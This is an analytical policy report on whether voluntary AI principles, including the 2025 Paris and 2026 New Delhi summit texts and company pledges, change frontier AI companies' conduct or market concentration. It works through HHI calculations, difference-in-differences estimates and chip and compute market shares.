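# Do voluntary international AI principles reduce market concentration or change how frontier AI companies behave?

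## What the promises cover and how an effect could be measured

Voluntary international AI principles are written commitments about how to develop, release or govern artificial intelligence, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Some come from governments and others from companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted an early set in 2019. Such commitments became more frequent in 2023, when the White House obtained safety promises from leading American AI companies and the G7 group of large economies drew up a code of conduct for developers. More came out of summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Many of these texts concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

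Most of the company promises deal with safety, such as testing models for severe risks or reporting the results. Some of the government texts, including the Paris summit statement, also favour open AI and a market that a few firms do not dominate. It is fairly easy to check whether signatories kept their promises, but much harder to tell whether the promises made any difference, and stating that second question precisely requires some definitions.

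### What makes a commitment voluntary

Lawyers call such commitments soft law, as opposed to the hard law of statutes, regulations and treaties. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, noted that scholars had used the concept for years without reaching consensus on it. In AI policy, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Google's philanthropic arm paid for, counts standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law, whether a firm, a non-profit, an industry association or a standards body wrote them. All of these are written commitments, and no court or regulator can punish a breach of one as such.

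The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, is working on a more exact definition for non-binding agreements between states, and its drafting committee provisionally adopted one in May 2026. Fife (2026), the committee's chair, explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the agreement must be in writing and its participants must be states or international organisations, though ministries, cities and other public bodies can also count. The agreement must also create no rights or obligations "as such" under international law and have no other binding effect under it. The committee included "as such" because a non-binding agreement can still matter legally in indirect ways. For example, it may help to show how states now understand an older treaty, or a country's own law may make it binding at home.

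The committee deliberately left private entities out of the definition, so it doesn't cover a company's pledge, even one made at an international summit. Any legal consequences have to come from national law. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice if it misled consumers. A vaguely worded pledge is a weak basis for such a case.

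How to measure a promise's effect also depends on whether a company or a state made it. A company that promises to publish its safety tests can quickly do so itself, so researchers can check its conduct directly. A government that promises to avoid concentrated AI development does not train models or set prices. It has to act first, for example by blocking a merger, funding a rival or buying from a smaller supplier, and then the market has to respond, which may take years. The promise can fail at either step, so it makes sense to look first for a government decision that followed from the pledge.

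### Four meanings of "open"

Policy texts use the word "open" for at least four different things.

Open weights means that a developer releases a model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, so that anyone with the right hardware can download and run the model, and usually adapt it, without going through the developer. Disclosure means publishing information about a model, such as its data, testing or risks, whether or not the weights are available. A developer can release a model's weights with almost no information about its training data, or publish hundreds of pages on the testing of a model that nobody outside the company can download.

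Faveri and colleagues divide interoperability into a technical kind, where systems and services connect, and a regulatory kind, where countries deliberately make their rules overlap so that a firm does not have to start afresh in each. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an expert meeting in April 2026 at which one participant wanted to keep the word for the technical kind and speak of "compatibility" between laws. Otherwise, the participant argued, people start to treat contested policy choices as technical necessities. That seems right, since the Model Context Protocol, a shared convention for how AI systems call on outside tools and what data passes between them, can work well between two countries that disagree about how to regulate the systems or the tools.

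Affordable access can be measured by price and availability. A closed model with a generous free tier does well on this measure but badly on open weights.

These four things may push market concentration in different directions. Open weights save a firm the cost of training its own model, so they should increase competition among companies that sell AI services. They do less for competition among companies that train the largest models, because training costs as much as before. Interoperability makes it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Disclosure may help customers compare products but is unlikely to change market shares much by itself. Cheap access could increase concentration, because the firms best able to give a product away are often the biggest. For example, a government could honour a promise of "open" AI by subsidising subscriptions to the market leader's closed model, which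 would increase the leader's market share.

### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, users or inputs. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total.

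In a hypothetical market with five firms, a new company enters and wins 10 percentage points of market share, all from the leader.

| Firm | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 900 |
| B | 25 | 625 | 25 | 625 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| D | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| E | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Entrant | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| HHI | | 2,750 | | 2,150 |

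The index drops by 600 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Here that number rises from about 3.6 to about 4.7.

Whether 2,150 is high depends on the threshold used. The merger guidelines that the FTC and the US Department of Justice published in December 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. If a merger leaves a market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points, the agencies presume that it harms competition. After the change of administration, *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a February 2025 memo from the FTC's new chairman, set out which standards staff should apply. The FTC announced that the 2023 guidelines were still in effect, explaining that rewriting guidelines is slow and expensive and that constant turnover damages the agencies' credibility. Chambers'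 *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide updated in July 2026, still describes the 2023 guidelines as shaping merger review.

So the invented market is highly concentrated both before and after the new company arrives. Under the previous guidelines, from 2010, the threshold was 2,500, and the same entry would have moved the market out of the top category. Anyone who reports that a market "stopped being highly concentrated" should say which year's threshold they mean. The threshold is also only a screen for mergers, so firms don't break the law just by operating in a market with a score of 2,750. A merger between firms C and D, however, would raise the index by twice the product of their shares (2 × 20 × 10 = 400), and the agencies would presume harm.

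A bigger difficulty is deciding what the market is. Suppose the original five firms hold only half of some wider market, and thousands of tiny firms share the rest. Each of the five shares halves, each square falls to a quarter, and the index drops from 2,750 to roughly 690, even though the firms themselves haven't changed. For AI, one could measure shares by revenue, users or computing power, and each would give a different number. Revenue leaves out some use of open-weight models, because a business can download one and run it on its own machines without buying anything from the developer. If a pledge led to more open releases, a revenue-based index could miss a good part of the effect.

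### Why compliance is not effect

Compliance means doing what a commitment says, whatever the reason. Effect means the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the commitment. If a company that has published a safety report with every model for two years signs a pledge to publish safety reports and carries on as before, it complies fully, but the pledge has so far had no effect. A promise can also have an effect even if the company breaks it. If a company promises ten reports and delivers six, but would otherwise have published two, the promise led to four more reports.

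Selection is part of the problem. Those who already follow a practice are more likely to promise it, because they have to change the least. Comparing signatories with everyone else will therefore overstate the pledge's effect.

Selection can also affect the text itself, and the best-known version of this argument concerns treaties. In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that states mostly comply with international agreements even though punishment is rare, and concluded that enforcement does not matter very much. They attributed breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and proposed better dispute resolution, technical and financial help, and transparency. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion about enforcement.

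They tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and she counts mistakes. She hears few in either place, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not checked whether her own orchestras switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states seldom spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they agreed to things that were easy to do.

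The equivalent of musical difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to connect depth to enforcement. Two countries would both gain from lower tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other keeps its word (a prisoner's dilemma). As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their numerical example, tariffs start at 100%. An agreement to cut them by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, while even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper agreements therefore need more punishment to sustain them, though the exact figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate assumed in the model.

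Their historical evidence is decent but uneven. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the two superpowers' land-based missile launchers at levels they had already reached or were about to reach. The second agreement allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They also point out that most of the cuts in emissions of ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the 1987 Montreal Protocol. That pattern fits the early cuts better than the full phase-out that later amendments required, and the protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it. Where cooperation deepened, as in world trade, enforcement grew with it. The old trade regime had used sanctions only once, whereas under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

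Some deep agreements do not fit the argument because they had little provision for enforcement. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapon, and the later strategic arms treaty cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues acknowledge these cases, but reply that nobody can say how deep the cuts were because the Soviet political system, whose behaviour would serve as the baseline, had ceased to exist. That reply is weaker for the missile treaty, which was signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. They also concede that their argument "fizzles" if situations with a real temptation to cheat are rarer than game theorists assume.

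All of this concerns states and mostly binding treaties, so applying it to AI pledges is an inference. It seems a reasonable one, since a pledge with no penalty is even harder to enforce than a treaty with a weak one, and its terms should be correspondingly easy to meet. But the argument applies only where a signatory would gain by cheating. If everyone benefits from using the same technical format, an agreement can change a great deal of conduct without penalties or sacrifice. A shallow promise can also matter later. A company that promised to keep publishing safety reports when that was easy might go on publishing when competition makes it harder. Its record would then show no change, even though the promise had prevented a decline.

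### Comparing signatories with non-signatories

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pledge, so researchers have to estimate it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conditions at the time of signing or the trend in the years before as a rough stand-in. Another option is to compare changes among signers with changes among non-signers, and the standard method for this is difference-in-differences.

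Suppose (the numbers are invented) that researchers score AI companies from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose, once before a pledge and once a year after it. The signatories' average goes from 40 to 60. The non-signatories' average goes from 35 to 50. A press release would probably say that signatories improved by 20 points. But companies that signed nothing improved by 15, so something other than a signature was pushing disclosure up, perhaps customers or a new law. The estimated effect is what remains:

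(60 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 20 − 15 = 5 points.

The signatories' 5-point head start does not bias the estimate, because the method subtracts it. The method does assume parallel trends, meaning that without the pledge, the signatories' average would have risen by the same 15 points as the non-signatories', to 55. Researchers cannot check this directly. They can check whether the two groups' averages changed by similar amounts in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

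If this assumption is wrong, the estimate can be too high or too low. Selection can affect the trend too. If signatories were already improving by 4 points a year more than non-signatories, the pledge accounts for only 1 of the 5 points. Non-signatories may also copy signatories, which makes the estimate too low. If 5 of the non-signatories' 15 points came from copying, the background trend was 10 points, and the pledge raised signatories' scores by 10 points, twice the estimate. The estimate is also too low if companies improve their practices shortly before signing, because that improvement is counted in the "before" score.

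Effects on frontier AI companies are hard to measure because there are so few of them. One company's change of policy can change the average substantially, and if nearly all of them sign the same pledge, there is no comparison group left. Effects on concentration are even harder to measure than effects on disclosure, because an HHI is calculated for a whole market, which signatories and non-signatories share, rather than for each company. Comparing countries that signed with countries that did not helps only a little when the same few companies sell to both. A more practical approach is to find out what let a new competitor into the market, or kept one out, and whether the promise contributed.

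### How a voluntary text might work

There are four main routes by which a text without penalties could still change what companies do, and each would leave different evidence behind.

- Reputation. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or goodwill with regulators. This only works if outsiders can see the breach, which is one reason the participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise described disclosure as the foundation of voluntary frameworks. It also needs somebody to react once they have seen it.
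- A shared reference point. Companies and governments that want to act may simply need a common text to point to. The same participants saw the OECD principles and the OECD's definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal one. The evidence would be matching definitions and procedures in places that had no obligation to match.
- Conditions on money. Faveri and colleagues describe procurement requirements, tax policy and research grants as the government's "power of the purse". A ministry that will only buy from suppliers who follow a code has given the code a price, and part of any effect then belongs to the contract.
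- Later adoption into law. Legislators can take over wording that companies have already agreed to, and a company that expects this may comply early. Tanner and colleagues give the example of the G7 reporting scheme, which connects to the transparency obligations in the European Union's AI Act. Timing is the main evidence here: a change in conduct that comes only after the law takes effect is hard to credit to the promise alone, although the promise may have made the law easier to write.

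## Government pledges at the Paris and New Delhi summits

In February 2025, France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. In the closing statement, 58 states named "avoiding market concentration" among their priorities, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A year later, at the next summit in New Delhi, both countries and 88 other states endorsed a declaration that does not mention market concentration.

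### What the Paris signatories promised

Two of the six priorities in the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), bear on competition. One is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The other is to make innovation thrive, partly by "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development".

Even the grammar of the second pledge is unclear. Taken literally, it means the signatories want to avoid the kind of concentration that drives industrial recovery, which can't be what they meant. The French presidency's English version, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has the same problem. The copy on Digital Watch, an internet policy website, has a comma after "concentration", which fixes the sentence.

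The signatories did not specify which market they meant. Companies compete to sell AI chips, rent out computing power, train models and build products on them. A country could have hundreds of competing chatbot companies that all depend on one chip supplier. The signatories also did not say how much concentration is too much, for example by adopting the American threshold of 1,800 on the HHI, and it is unclear whether "avoiding" concentration means reducing it or only stopping it from rising. They set no deadline and made nobody responsible for carrying out the pledge.

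It is therefore hard to see how a government could break this promise, since there is nothing definite to check. If one signatory buys AI services from a small local company, another blocks a merger, and a third does nothing because it considers its market competitive enough, all three can claim to be complying.

The word "open" is just as vague. The signatories describe the summit's solutions as "focusing on open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks", which presumably refers to open weights or open-source software. The reference to frameworks leaves each government free to restrict such models. Elsewhere they praise an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach", which concerns who takes part in the discussion. They don't define the word in their list of priorities, where it could mean open models, open participation, disclosure or cheap access.

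Under the heading "To deliver on these priorities", the signatories listed a platform for public-interest AI, a discussion of AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. They did not include a merger rule, a purchasing policy or a limit on exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies. The platform comes closest to a competition measure, since it could help new developers get started.

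The concentration clause was in the text before the leaders arrived. According to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which labels the statement an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, all EU governments had voted to endorse it by 6 February. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft of 7 February, contains the clause in its final wording. Negotiators later changed a nearby sentence, which said in the draft that signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" and in the final version that they only took note of discussions about governance in other forums. They did not change the concentration clause, so the governments that planned to sign apparently did not object to it.

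### Who signed and who refused

The Canadian list has 58 states, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's list of 11 February has 73 entries because it also includes bodies such as the OECD, several non-profits and one technology company, Hugging Face. It names Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, so it contains 57 different states. Climate Action, which organises environmental conferences, counted 61.

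No frontier developer is on the French list. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, so its promise of open AI committed it to continue what its business already depended on, which is a small example of selection.

The United States gave no immediate reason for refusing, the Reuters journalists Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill noted at the time. The British broadcaster LBC mentioned reports that the Americans had concerns about words including "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit gave a better idea of the administration's thinking. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

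The British government gave fairly consistent reasons for not signing the statement. On the day, Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Two weeks later, Lord Vallance, a minister, repeated both points in a written answer to Parliament and added that the government agreed with much of the statement (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability, cybersecurity and work.

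In April, Baroness Kramer, a member of the House of Lords, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), covering the summit for the regulatory news service MLex, reported speculation that Britain mostly wanted to stay close to the United States.

Neither refusal seems to have been about market concentration. In the same speech, Vance argued that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the conservative outlet The Post Millennial. He also pledged to keep large and small developers "on a level playing field", according to The Daily Signal, another conservative outlet. He wanted lighter regulation, on the theory that large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules and small ones cannot. In the same month, the FTC decided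 to keep the stricter merger guidelines of 2023.

The United States is a difficult comparison case because it refused to make the Paris promise, but its government made a similar promise of its own and already had merger rules. If the American market later became less concentrated than the European one, that would not necessarily mean the Paris statement had failed, because both sides claimed to be pursuing competition, though in different ways.

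### Money and other consequences of the Paris summit

The main financial result was Current AI, a non-profit launched at the summit to fund AI projects in the public interest. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity that supports it, put the initial investment at $400 million and the goal at $2.5 billion over five years. The French government contributed €100 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). Other backers include the Ford Foundation, the software company Salesforce and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says it aims to provide a public alternative that anyone can use for free, and that its backers expect no financial return.

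By July 2026, 17 months after the launch, commitments to Current AI still totaled only a little over $400 million, about 16% of the target, with 28% of the five years gone. According to Stanciuc, it had only just started spending. A new foundation needs time to hire people and choose projects, so the slow start is weak evidence of what it will achieve later. But it is very unlikely to have changed anyone's market share by July 2026.

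Even the full $2.5 billion would be small for this industry. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, puts the AI investment that companies and others announced around the New Delhi summit at over $200 billion. Announcements often exceed actual spending, but even a tenth of that total would be far more than $2.5 billion. Current AI could still make a difference in neglected areas where modest sums can achieve a lot, such as collecting speech recordings in a language with few digital texts.

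Data is one of its three areas of funding, and the effect of free data on competition is uncertain. A start-up that wants to build a health assistant for speakers of a neglected language first has to collect text and recordings. A free dataset saves it that expense, so more companies can afford to enter the market. But leading companies such as Google and OpenAI can download the same dataset, and they already have the computing power and customers to make use of it, so their market share may not fall.

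It is also doubtful that the promise to avoid concentration produced this money. The signatories wrote that founding members "have launched" the platform, so the platform and the promise came out of the same preparations. In the launch press release (Current AI, 2025), President Macron and the organisation's founder, Martin Tisné, both presented the organisation as a way to spread access to AI. The donors could have made the same gifts without the concentration clause. The summit probably mattered more, because it gave France a deadline for an announcement and brought governments, charities and companies together. Without it, some of the donors might have given less, or given later and separately.

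France's €100 million is still the clearest example of a government decision connected to the Paris summit. New laws and competition cases would be harder to attribute to the summit. A competition authority can block a merger only with powers under its own competition law, and most authorities had those powers long before 2025. If officials quoted the summit statement in a decision, that would show they knew about it, but they might have decided the same way without it. Better evidence would be a new power or budget whose sponsors cited the Paris promise as their reason, particularly in a country that had shown little interest in AI competition before.

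### How the New Delhi Declaration differs

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration contains 90 states plus the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Counts vary for this summit too. The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported 86 countries just after the announcement. A table by Singh and colleagues gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which seems to count the organisations twice.

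| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | "avoiding market concentration" | No mention |
| Openness | AI should be "open"; focus on "open AI models" | "Open-source AI applications", "where appropriate", can help AI spread |
| Access | "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | Importance of "affordability of and access to AI resources" |
| Variety of developers | "reinforcing the diversity of the AI ecosystem" | "resilient AI ecosystems", as an aim of a separate charter |
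| Safety | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| States | 58 | 90 |
| US and UK | Neither signed | Both endorsed |

The New Delhi text drops the concentration clause and does not contain the words "market" or "competition". Its treatment of openness is also narrower. Governments agreed in Paris that AI in general should be open, but in New Delhi they only observed that open-source applications, like "other accessible AI approaches", can make it easier to reuse AI systems in new places, which does not commit them to any action.

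The New Delhi text is somewhat more specific about affordability. The governments recognised that affordable access is critical if all countries are to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". Singh and colleagues see the focus on computing power, data and open-source models as a direct response to the inequalities that determine which countries can produce AI and which only consume it. This concern is about concentration among countries rather than companies. Making AI affordable to more countries does not necessarily reduce concentration among companies, because cheap access can also strengthen the market leader.

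The New Delhi declaration also uses weaker verbs than the Paris statement. In Paris the governments "affirmed" their priorities, while in New Delhi they mostly recognised the importance of things. Six times they "take note" of a document or platform, which in diplomatic language usually means acknowledging that it exists without approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and once in the Paris statement. Both texts are non-binding, so the repetition has no legal effect, but it suggests that some governments wanted a lot of reassurance on this point.

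One of the documents they noted was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration describes as a voluntary framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support local innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, roughly a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. The others may have found it too demanding, fewer countries may have taken part in the working group behind it, or many may have seen no need to sign a second non-binding text at the same summit.

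### Whether weaker wording brought wider support

Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, support grew from 58 states to 90, while the concentration clause and several other commitments disappeared. This seems to fit the argument that governments gain signatures by asking for less. The details support that explanation for the United States, but much less strongly for most of the other new signatories.

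Four words reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. Three of them, "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", do not appear in the New Delhi declaration, and the fourth, "open", appears only in "open-source". Singh and colleagues describe the declaration as centred on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical" governance, but of those three words it contains only "voluntary". The absence of the disputed words is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the reports of the American objections were second-hand. The concentration clause was not among the disputed phrases, and may have disappeared along with them when the drafters started from a new structure.

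British behaviour is harder to explain in this way. In 2025, ministers complained that the Paris text was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. By those standards, the New Delhi text was hardly an improvement. It has less on governance, since it leaves out the UN dialogue and scientific panel that the Paris signatories supported. It has a paragraph on the security of AI systems but does not mention national security. A wish to align with Washington would explain both decisions, and a wish to support India's summit might too.

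For most of the others, the host seems to have mattered more than the wording. Fifty-one states signed both texts, 39 signed only the New Delhi text, and seven signed only the Paris text. The 39 newcomers include India's neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal and Sri Lanka. These countries may well have signed because India invited them and put development at the centre of the agenda. Nigeria and South Africa are among the seven that did not sign the New Delhi text, even though it was weaker.

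Negotiators had settled the wording before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final version and has no concentration clause. The draft is labelled "revised", so there was at least one earlier version. Someone may have removed a concentration clause from that version, or nobody may have proposed one. In the second case, the omission would reflect India's priorities rather than a concession.

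Dropping the Paris clause on market concentration probably made little practical difference, because the clause had no definition, deadline or responsible body. A competition official or campaigner in one of the 58 countries can still quote the Paris statement, which the later text doesn't cancel, but can no longer say that each summit reaffirms the goal of avoiding concentration. American and British officials have no such summit promise to quote.

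### The companies' commitments in New Delhi

Companies at the same summit made separate promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* also lists Google, Microsoft and four Indian developers: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Most of the leading American developers supported these commitments, unlike the Paris statement.

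According to Fortune (2026), companies made two commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, and to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts. India's technology ministry hoped the usage data would help governments plan for AI's effects on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Neither commitment deals with open weights, prices or market concentration. The testing commitment would involve disclosure only if companies published their results.

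Both commitments leave the companies a lot of discretion. In The Digital Watch's transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, introduced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, the last three of which were versions of the promise about languages. He gave no timetable, measure of success or arrangement for oversight. Companies can also choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. A company could reasonably claim to have kept the promise on usage data whether it published monthly figures for every country or a single chart.

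Some signatories were already publishing this kind of information. In February 2025, a year before the summit, Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series of reports on which work tasks people use its Claude models for. OpenAI and outside economists published a large study of how people use ChatGPT in September 2025, and in November OpenAI released IndQA, a test of its models' knowledge of Indian languages and culture. The commitments mostly described work these companies were already doing, so selection makes it hard to credit the pledge with what came afterwards.

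Microsoft's record is similar, although the dates are less clear. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tests called Samiksha, which Microsoft and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The health workers explained which words patients use and how long they want answers to be. Bhatia and colleagues were writing only two months after the summit, and a project like this takes time, so Microsoft had probably started before it signed. Microsoft has also supported open datasets in African languages, including Kiswahili and Tanzanian Sign Language. These may help developers build better models, but supporting them hardly counts towards this commitment, which is about testing models.

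If Anthropic only continues its existing usage reports, it will comply with the agreement, but this won't show that the agreement changed its behavior. New details, such as figures by language or by region within India, would be better evidence of an effect. A first regular report from a company that had never published usage data would be stronger evidence, especially if similar companies outside the agreement published nothing. However, few large American developers are outside the agreement to allow that comparison.

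More testing would not necessarily be useful. Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society organisations and universities, welcomed the language commitment as a big step forward but worried that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They cite a Microsoft Research review that found that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating English tests is a cheap way to fill the gap, but translated tests can miss what people need. Tuberculosis is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test might contain few of the questions that Indian patients would ask. Bhatia and colleagues want local experts to help design the tests, independent researchers to run some of them, and companies to publish detailed results regularly, none of which the commitments require.

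The language commitment could work against smaller developers. Sarvam and other Indian companies compete partly by handling Indian languages better than foreign models do. If OpenAI and Google test their models more thoroughly in Hindi or Tamil and fix the weaknesses they find, Indian users will benefit, but the local companies will lose some of that advantage. The market could therefore become more concentrated even if every signatory keeps its promise. Publishing detailed test results might have the opposite effect by showing customers where a local model is better.

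## How concentrated frontier AI is and what has changed it

A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips. The market for AI models is more competitive, and by one estimate its concentration has halved since 2023. Most of that decline came before February 2025, when 58 states promised in Paris to avoid market concentration, and the decline has since slowed. By then, competition authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States had also published non-binding principles for AI markets, but they decided their cases on the big AI partnerships under existing merger law.

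### Chips

The research institute Epoch AI compares AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power on paper. By this measure, Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the computing power that five leading chip designers supplied in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, a data graphics website. Google had about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei 3%. These shares give an HHI of about 4,800, far above the American threshold of 1,800. *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths.

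The index depends heavily on which chips are counted. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which alone would add 7,400 points to the index. That estimate may leave out chips that companies make for their own use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that Google was the only direct buyer of its own chips until 2026.

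China's chip market is different because American export controls keep out Nvidia's best chips. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) reports, citing the research firm IDC, that Nvidia had 34% of Chinese sales in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%. Those two shares add about 1,940 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and smaller suppliers would add a little more. However, IDC counts chips, and Huawei's may differ from Nvidia's in computing power.

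It is hard to say how quickly Nvidia is losing market share worldwide, because Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else. A chart of the full period would therefore show Nvidia falling from 100% even if its actual share had not changed. There are some real signs of a shift, though, as smaller rivals were winning over Nvidia customers even before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

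Nvidia's largest customers are also designing their own chips. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, splits Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion by type of buyer. Hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies such as Amazon and Google, spent $60.1 billion. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies and AI labs, which make no competing chips. If the hyperscalers replace Nvidia's products with their own, the HHI for chips will fall, but the same few companies will control more of what AI developers need.

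New chip designers would still depend on a handful of manufacturers. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips use, which only three companies make. Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach these markets because they are in foreign or state hands, which leaves governments with export controls and subsidies. This slightly overstates the problem, since competition authorities sometimes act against foreign companies, but no Paris signatory could break up TSMC.

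### Computing power

Akimitsu gives cloud computing as a whole a score of 1,410, with three companies holding 63% of the market. That market includes ordinary business computing as well as AI.

AI chips alone give a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Meta had roughly a tenth. The HHI therefore lies between about 1,200 and 1,500, depending on how the remaining 36 percentage points are split among Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated but has not reached the American threshold.

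Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of what five frontier developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 11% |
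| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 4% |
| HHI | | about 2,220 | about 330, plus other users |

The world total here, 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation at the time, is a rough figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimates for individual companies are also uncertain; Google DeepMind, for example, could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

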